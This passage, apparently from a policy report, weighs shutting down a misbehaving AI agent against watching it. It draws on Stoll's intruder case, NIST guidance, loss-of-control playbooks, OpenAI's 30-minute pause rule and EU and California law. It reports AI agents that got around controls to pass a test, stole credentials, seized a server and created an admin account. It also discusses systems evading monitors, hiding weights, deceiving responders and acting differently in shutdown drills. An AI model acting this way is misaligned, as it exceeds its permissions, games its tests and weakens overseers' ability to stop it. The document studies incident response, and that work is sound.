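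Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that charging operators for the harm they impose on others doesn't produce the best outcome, because developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are and a regulator can't see what each of them believes. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and an experiment in a sandbox, then use the results of any experiment to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. A similar procedure could apply after an incident, with an outsider deciding when an operator may return a system to normal use. This would be too slow for the first hour, when the simplest protection is to keep a system running under surveillance only if the operator alone would bear any damage. Otherwise, the operator should get the consent of the people at risk, as Trajectory Labs belatedly did with Epoch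 AI.

### Waiting for proof

Huang and colleagues warn that loss of control is fully observable only afterwards, when people may have missed their chance to prevent it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* cautions that the worst incidents may be impossible to detect, trace to a source or recover from. This is an argument for shutting a system down at early, ambiguous signs of danger, since anyone who keeps watching until the danger is certain will probably have waited too long.

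How early responders should stop a system depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed danger. If stopping a harmless system does 100 units of harm and failing to stop a dangerous one does 10,000, responders should stop a system once they think there is about a 1% chance that it is dangerous. At that level of suspicion, as many as 99 in every 100 stops would be false alarms. That many may be justified, but operators who deal with them week after week may be tempted to raise the threshold.

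The main argument for watching is that an operator who shuts a system down at every sign of misbehaviour never sees how the misbehaviour develops. Developers will then build stronger systems with little idea of what the weaker ones would have done, and their mistakes will do more harm. Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) gives this argument some theoretical support. He finds that if people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, they should generally adopt it faster, so that the harms come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if they can reverse it, so the paper gives little support to watching a system that might escape. Conitzer notes that his worry about developers simply restarting a system applies to any safety method that relies on shutdown.

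The reply holds only if people have to let real misbehaviour continue in order to learn from it. Huang and colleagues tried to predict loss of control from contained tests instead. They gave 13 models 29 tasks that measured their motives, their dangerous abilities and their skill at evading monitors, and combined the results into one score per model. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure when a model completed the harmful goal without the monitor noticing. The scores correlated strongly with the models' average failure rates (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but less strongly with failures in individual scenarios (0.57). So contained tests can apparently show which models are riskier, but are less useful for predicting what a model will do in a particular situation.

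The failures were also simulated, so the study can't show how well the score would predict a real failure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 earlier studies of dangerous properties such as deception and self-replication, and found none whose results clearly carry over to real use. It suggests that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly. The reply has some force, because a real incident may provide evidence that no laboratory can safely produce.

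Gan's model suggests that this evidence is most valuable early on. In his main scenario, where development takes 18 months at full speed, a month's pause for learning at the start reduces the total hazard by 0.117. Later pauses help less, and after about month 16 they do more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the lessons to make safer. But lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless over the period, and research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start to about month nine. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, and the learning in the model comes from safety research, not from letting misbehaviour continue.

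If the same pattern holds for incidents, watching is easiest to justify when a system is too weak to do much harm but similar enough to its successors for the lessons to carry over. As systems get stronger, operators should watch for less time after the same odd query from an agent like SalesGenie, unless isolation and monitoring improve at least as fast.

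## What do existing rules and response plans tell operators to do?

Few responders will calculate *V′* and *λ* during an emergency. Most will follow the plan their organisation wrote beforehand, if it has one. Computer security teams have the most experience with such plans because they face a similar choice whenever they find a human intruder. They can lock the intruder out, or watch to learn who it is and what else the intruder has broken into.

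### Stoll's intruder

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, a computer manager at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent error in the accounts for computer time and found that someone had broken in. The laboratory could have shut the intruder out at once, but it let him keep his access while Stoll printed out what the intruder typed and tried to trace the connection.

Stoll recorded the traffic on the incoming lines, where the intruder couldn't see or alter the equipment. *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, his 1988 article, describes how the intruder used Berkeley as a base for attacking other computers, many of them military. The intruder tried to enter about 450 and got into more than 30. Tracing him required long connections, so the laboratory planted files about a fictitious military network, and he stayed on the line to copy them. The trace led to Markus Hess in Hanover,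 West Germany, who was selling what he found to the Soviet KGB. A German court convicted him and two others of espionage in 1990.

The laboratory's own records could never have identified Hess, so watching him gave Stoll information he couldn't have got any other way. But it took nearly a year, and other people bore most of the danger. At one point Hess entered a computer running a medical experiment, and Stoll thought a patient could have been badly hurt. Stoll could at least interrupt Hess when he tried to get something sensitive, which he did by jangling his keys across the wires to make the connection seem noisy.

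### NIST's warning about delay

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later gave much more cautious advice in its incident handling guide, SP 800-61. Revision 2, published in 2012, listed six criteria for choosing how to contain an incident: potential damage and theft, the need to preserve evidence, the effect on services, the time and resources required, how fully the measure would work, and how long it would have to last. NIST also said organisations should write a separate strategy for each major type of incident in advance.

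NIST called letting an attack continue in order to watch it "delayed containment" and described it as dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or break into other systems. The only form of monitoring it accepted was redirecting the attacker into a sandbox, and it advised talking to lawyers even about that. NIST also warned that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses its system to attack somebody else.

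Stoll's surveillance would have failed this test because Hess was attacking military computers through a live machine at Berkeley. Epoch AI came closer to passing when it sent agents' requests to a decoy, but the agents could still reach its real site.

Revision 3 replaced this guide in April 2025. It organises incident response around the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), making it part of year-round risk management. It sets out results to achieve, such as containing incidents and preserving the integrity of incident data. NIST decided that the practical details now change too quickly for a single document and directed readers to online resources. Revision 3 omits much of the earlier step-by-step advice, including the detailed discussion of delayed containment, so it offers less help with this decision than the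 2012 version did.

Private companies don't have to follow NIST's guides, but the guides still influence AI plans. Gruetzemacher, for example, based the steps of his framework on the life cycle in revision 2, a year after revision 3 had replaced it.

### How an agent differs from an intruder

Much of the older advice also applies to AI agents. Responders still don't know what the intruder wants, they may not know about every stolen password, and waiting may harm other people. Stoll's recorders are also a good model for monitoring an agent that might edit its own transcript.

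Speed is an obvious difference. Hess typed at human speed, so Stoll had time to reach for his keys. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, on July 11 an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's machines opened it and leaked internal data. By 05:04, Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board, where the other agents could use them. The sequence took 29 minutes, less time than many companies would need to get the right people on a call.

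The number of attackers also matters. Stoll watched only Hess, who had to sleep and could be in only one place at a time. A human can't follow the roughly 700 agents that joined the July attack, so other AI systems have to do most of the watching. An agent may also be able to copy itself.

In other ways, an operator has an easier task than Stoll did if the agent is its own. It can pause the agent, read its chain of thought and run the same weights again next week. If Stoll had locked Hess out, he would have lost track of him, and Hess might have come back by another route. Stoll also mainly wanted to find out who the intruder was, which the operator of an AI agent already knows. An outside victim such as Hugging Face doesn't know this and is in much the same position as Stoll, but its opponent moves far faster. The comparison therefore gives developers little reason to watch for long and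 outside victims more reason, though watching is also more dangerous for outside victims.

### Plans written for loss of control

Gruetzemacher gives different advice for adversarial and accidental incidents. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how systems interact, for example when many agents act together faster than anyone can supervise them.

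For accidental incidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which stop a system automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves its safe range. At the lowest level, the AI equivalents include automatic kill switches, limits on how fast a system can make decisions, and points where a human has to approve the next step. If the circuit-breaker is compromised, it should leave the system disconnected.

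For adversarial incidents, he recommends escalating levels of response. The lowest level includes enhanced monitoring, isolating particular systems and deploying AI countermeasures. Senior officials must authorise the higher levels, and responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

The response to an accident can start with a kill switch because a circuit-breaker is designed on the assumption that the trouble will end once the systems are disconnected. A false alarm then does little harm, since people can soon switch everything back on. A hostile system may adapt to whatever responders do, so they need to plan a sequence of steps, starting with monitoring. But Gruetzemacher also describes a short period when a capable system has escaped and hasn't yet set up backups elsewhere. Responders who spend that period monitoring the system could lose their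 best chance to stop it.

The larger difficulty is that responders have to know which kind of incident they are dealing with. He leaves detection and verification outside his framework and acknowledges that some cases overlap. In the July attack, which is one such case, the agents deliberately got around OpenAI's controls, which looks adversarial. But they did so to pass a test and through coordination that nobody had planned, which fits his description of an accident. If a developer can freeze all the agents on its own machines, it makes sense to treat an unclear case as an accident first, because a pause is easy to reverse.

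Gruetzemacher gives an example of why containing a system isn't the same as neutralising it. A system could have pieces of its weights hidden on thousands of home devices, with a small program that reads the news and restarts the system when people seem to be relaxing their emergency measures. Responders who relax before they have dealt with the hidden pieces would face the same problem again, much as OpenAI did after its restart on July 7. In accidental cases, he suggests first restarting the system in a "safe mode" for diagnostics.

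His distinction allows people to keep a contained system running under surveillance while they work out how to neutralise it, though he warns that the system may try to persuade or deceive them.

Other plans contain less about the choice itself. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks. They want developers to define escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. These recommendations list what a plan should contain, but they don't include a threshold.

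*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a set of warning levels, adapted from a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. The levels are based on seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. At level 1, researchers have seen these indicators only in experiments. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several incidents. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, signs of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work.

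The levels describe the state of the evidence across the whole field, so they can't determine what to do about one agent. An operator could still use them, for instance by stopping any run in which three indicators appear together. Waiting for level 5 would make no sense, because at that level, by definition, stopping the system would no longer work.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concentrates on prevention. It advises operators to consider where a system will work, which tools its task requires, and the fewest permissions it needs. For SalesGenie, this would mean asking whether an agent that reads sales reports needs to search the whole of Drive. Limits like these lower the hazard *λ* in advance, so responders have more time if something goes wrong. The playbook also warns that advanced systems may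 manipulate people into granting more access, which is a particular danger when staff are in contact with an agent they are monitoring.

The scale from deviation to strict loss of control comes from the playbook. An incident is a deviation if it causes less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. The July attack and the other incidents of 2026 fell below that threshold. Stix and colleagues list as an open research question which deviations warn of something worse and what interventions they should trigger, so the playbook doesn't settle how operators should respond to the incidents they are actually facing.

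They also describe "suspended" loss of control, in which a system could already cause a disaster but hasn't yet, perhaps because it is still gathering resources. People may not know why nothing has happened. They advise strict monitoring in that situation, along with emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and argue that the risk must be reassessed whenever a system's abilities, tools or permissions change.

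### What RAND's players asked for

The participants in RAND's simulated crisis had no plan to follow, so the exercise shows which questions come up first. In the first half of each session, they didn't know who was behind the cyberattack, and they disagreed about what to do because each suspect called for a different response. They wanted to deter China if it had attacked, but wanted its help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues report that participants therefore made it a high priority to find out quickly who was responsible.

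They did not want to wait to find out who the attacker was, so they looked for steps that would be right in any case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow, they also leaned toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. Isolating first and investigating afterward is a sensible order for a real incident.

These participants saw tracking compromised systems as a step toward shutting them down, and they mainly doubted whether a targeted shutdown was possible. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first. Some suggested building physical switches into robots and other equipment, because a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network.

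The exercise is weak evidence about how governments would behave. Each session lasted two hours. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts filled the rest.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule is much more specific. Staff should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect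 concerning activity, so an agent could continue for about an hour even if everyone meets the deadlines.

The rule allows only a short period of surveillance and makes stopping the default. Staff can pause the agent if any doubt remains, without proving that it is dangerous. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a 1% chance of danger justified stopping. Because the rule requires a pause rather than deletion, it also keeps the agent's state available, although OpenAI's description of the rule doesn't mention saving a snapshot.

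The events of July 19 suggest how much difference such a rule could make. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Between those times, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a server outside their container and created an administrator account. A pause at 12:33 would have come before all of this. However, OpenAI applies the rule to the most severe alerts, and staff might not have put this one in that category because it came from ordinary security software and concerned unusual account activity.

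On June 27, when OpenAI's staff let the run continue, the rule would also have changed their question to whether the alert was false. It wasn't, because agents really were scanning the network. Here too, the rule helps only if the monitors rate the alert as severe.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires the monitoring during training and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires the monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, an expense that smaller companies may be unwilling to pay.

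For less severe problems during training, OpenAI plans to set thresholds for immediate containment, for fixing the problem while training continues, and for fixing it before the next training run. The last of these allows some misbehaviour to continue until the run ends, which may be reasonable for minor cheating if the model doesn't learn from it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. As an intermediate step, OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages don't respond. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the plan for automated shutdown in a September 2 letter to two members of Congress.

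Some of OpenAI's customers already have the monitoring described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which can automatically stop a conversation when it identifies a possible problem, before a person decides what to do. OpenAI tells customers that a flag means only that somebody needs to review the agent's actions, and that the system can flag legitimate activity.

Only automatic stopping is fast enough for an attack like the 29-minute one on July 11. But it depends on the monitors, which have blind spots. It would also be much less wasteful if the software froze the agent instead of ending its run.

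| Plan | When to stop | When to watch |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, revision 2 | As a rule, without delaying in order to watch | Only in a sandbox, after legal advice |
| Gruetzemacher | Automatically in accidents; in authorised steps against an adversary | On the lowest rung, alongside isolation, and after containment |
| Somani and colleagues | No threshold yet; developers should set one | To detect early signs |
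| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Not tied to a warning level | At every level |
| Stix and colleagues | Open question for minor incidents | Constantly, with few permissions |
| Players in RAND's exercise | Once they can identify compromised systems | To find those systems; captured copies for study |
| OpenAI | Within 30 minutes of a severe alert, unless it is false | During those 30 minutes, and longer for lesser problems |

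### Drills

All these plans assume that the system stops when someone tries to stop it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing this in a "stand-down drill" before giving an agent access to any system. The organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has no remaining access and has stopped all activity. The organisation must also repeat the drill with agents working as a team, because the July attack showed that testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

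In a shutdown drill for SalesGenie, its owners would check that its window shows no new activity, test whether its old password still works, look for programs it had left running, search for scheduled jobs and see whether any email went out in the next hour. They should check these things using records that SalesGenie can't edit. They could also practise taking a snapshot during the drill, to find out how long it takes and whether the copy works.

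A successful drill is limited evidence that an agent will stop in a real incident. If an agent stops in 100 out of 100 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate about 21 agents in a group of 700 would keep going. Agents may also behave better if they recognise a drill. Drills are better evidence about controls that work without the agent's cooperation.

### What the law requires

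The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or decide who gets a job. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. It lists loss of control among the risks they must assess and reduce, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how that company does so. Under the code, a developer that learns its model was involved in an incident must file a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers must keep the information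 they gather about an incident for at least five years, but they have no specific duty to capture what a shutdown would destroy, such as the memory of a running machine.

It is unclear how far these duties apply to a prototype like the one behind most of the July attack. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

The rules for high-risk systems bear more directly on the choice between shutting a system down and watching it. Once they apply, people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. Organisations using one must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.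 The Act doesn't settle whether a shutdown that wipes the system's memory would count as such an alteration. SalesGenie, which reads sales reports, would probably not be a high-risk system.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework covering how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". Developers must report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, so it may not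 have met either definition.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to describe when they would do so, taking into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

Neither the EU nor California tells developers of general-purpose models whether to stop a misbehaving system or keep it running under surveillance. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, as The Next Web notes. But this power removes a product from sale, possibly after a long procedure, so it is of little use in the first hour of an incident on a developer's own servers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US government order a shutdown, is still a bill.

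Until a law settles the matter, operators have to decide for themselves, and ordinary liability law gives them a reason to lean toward stopping the system. Pausing an agent too early mostly harms the company and its customers, but a company that knowingly lets its agent keep attacking third parties could face the kind of claim that NIST warned about in 2012. Its surveillance records would be evidence of what it knew and when.
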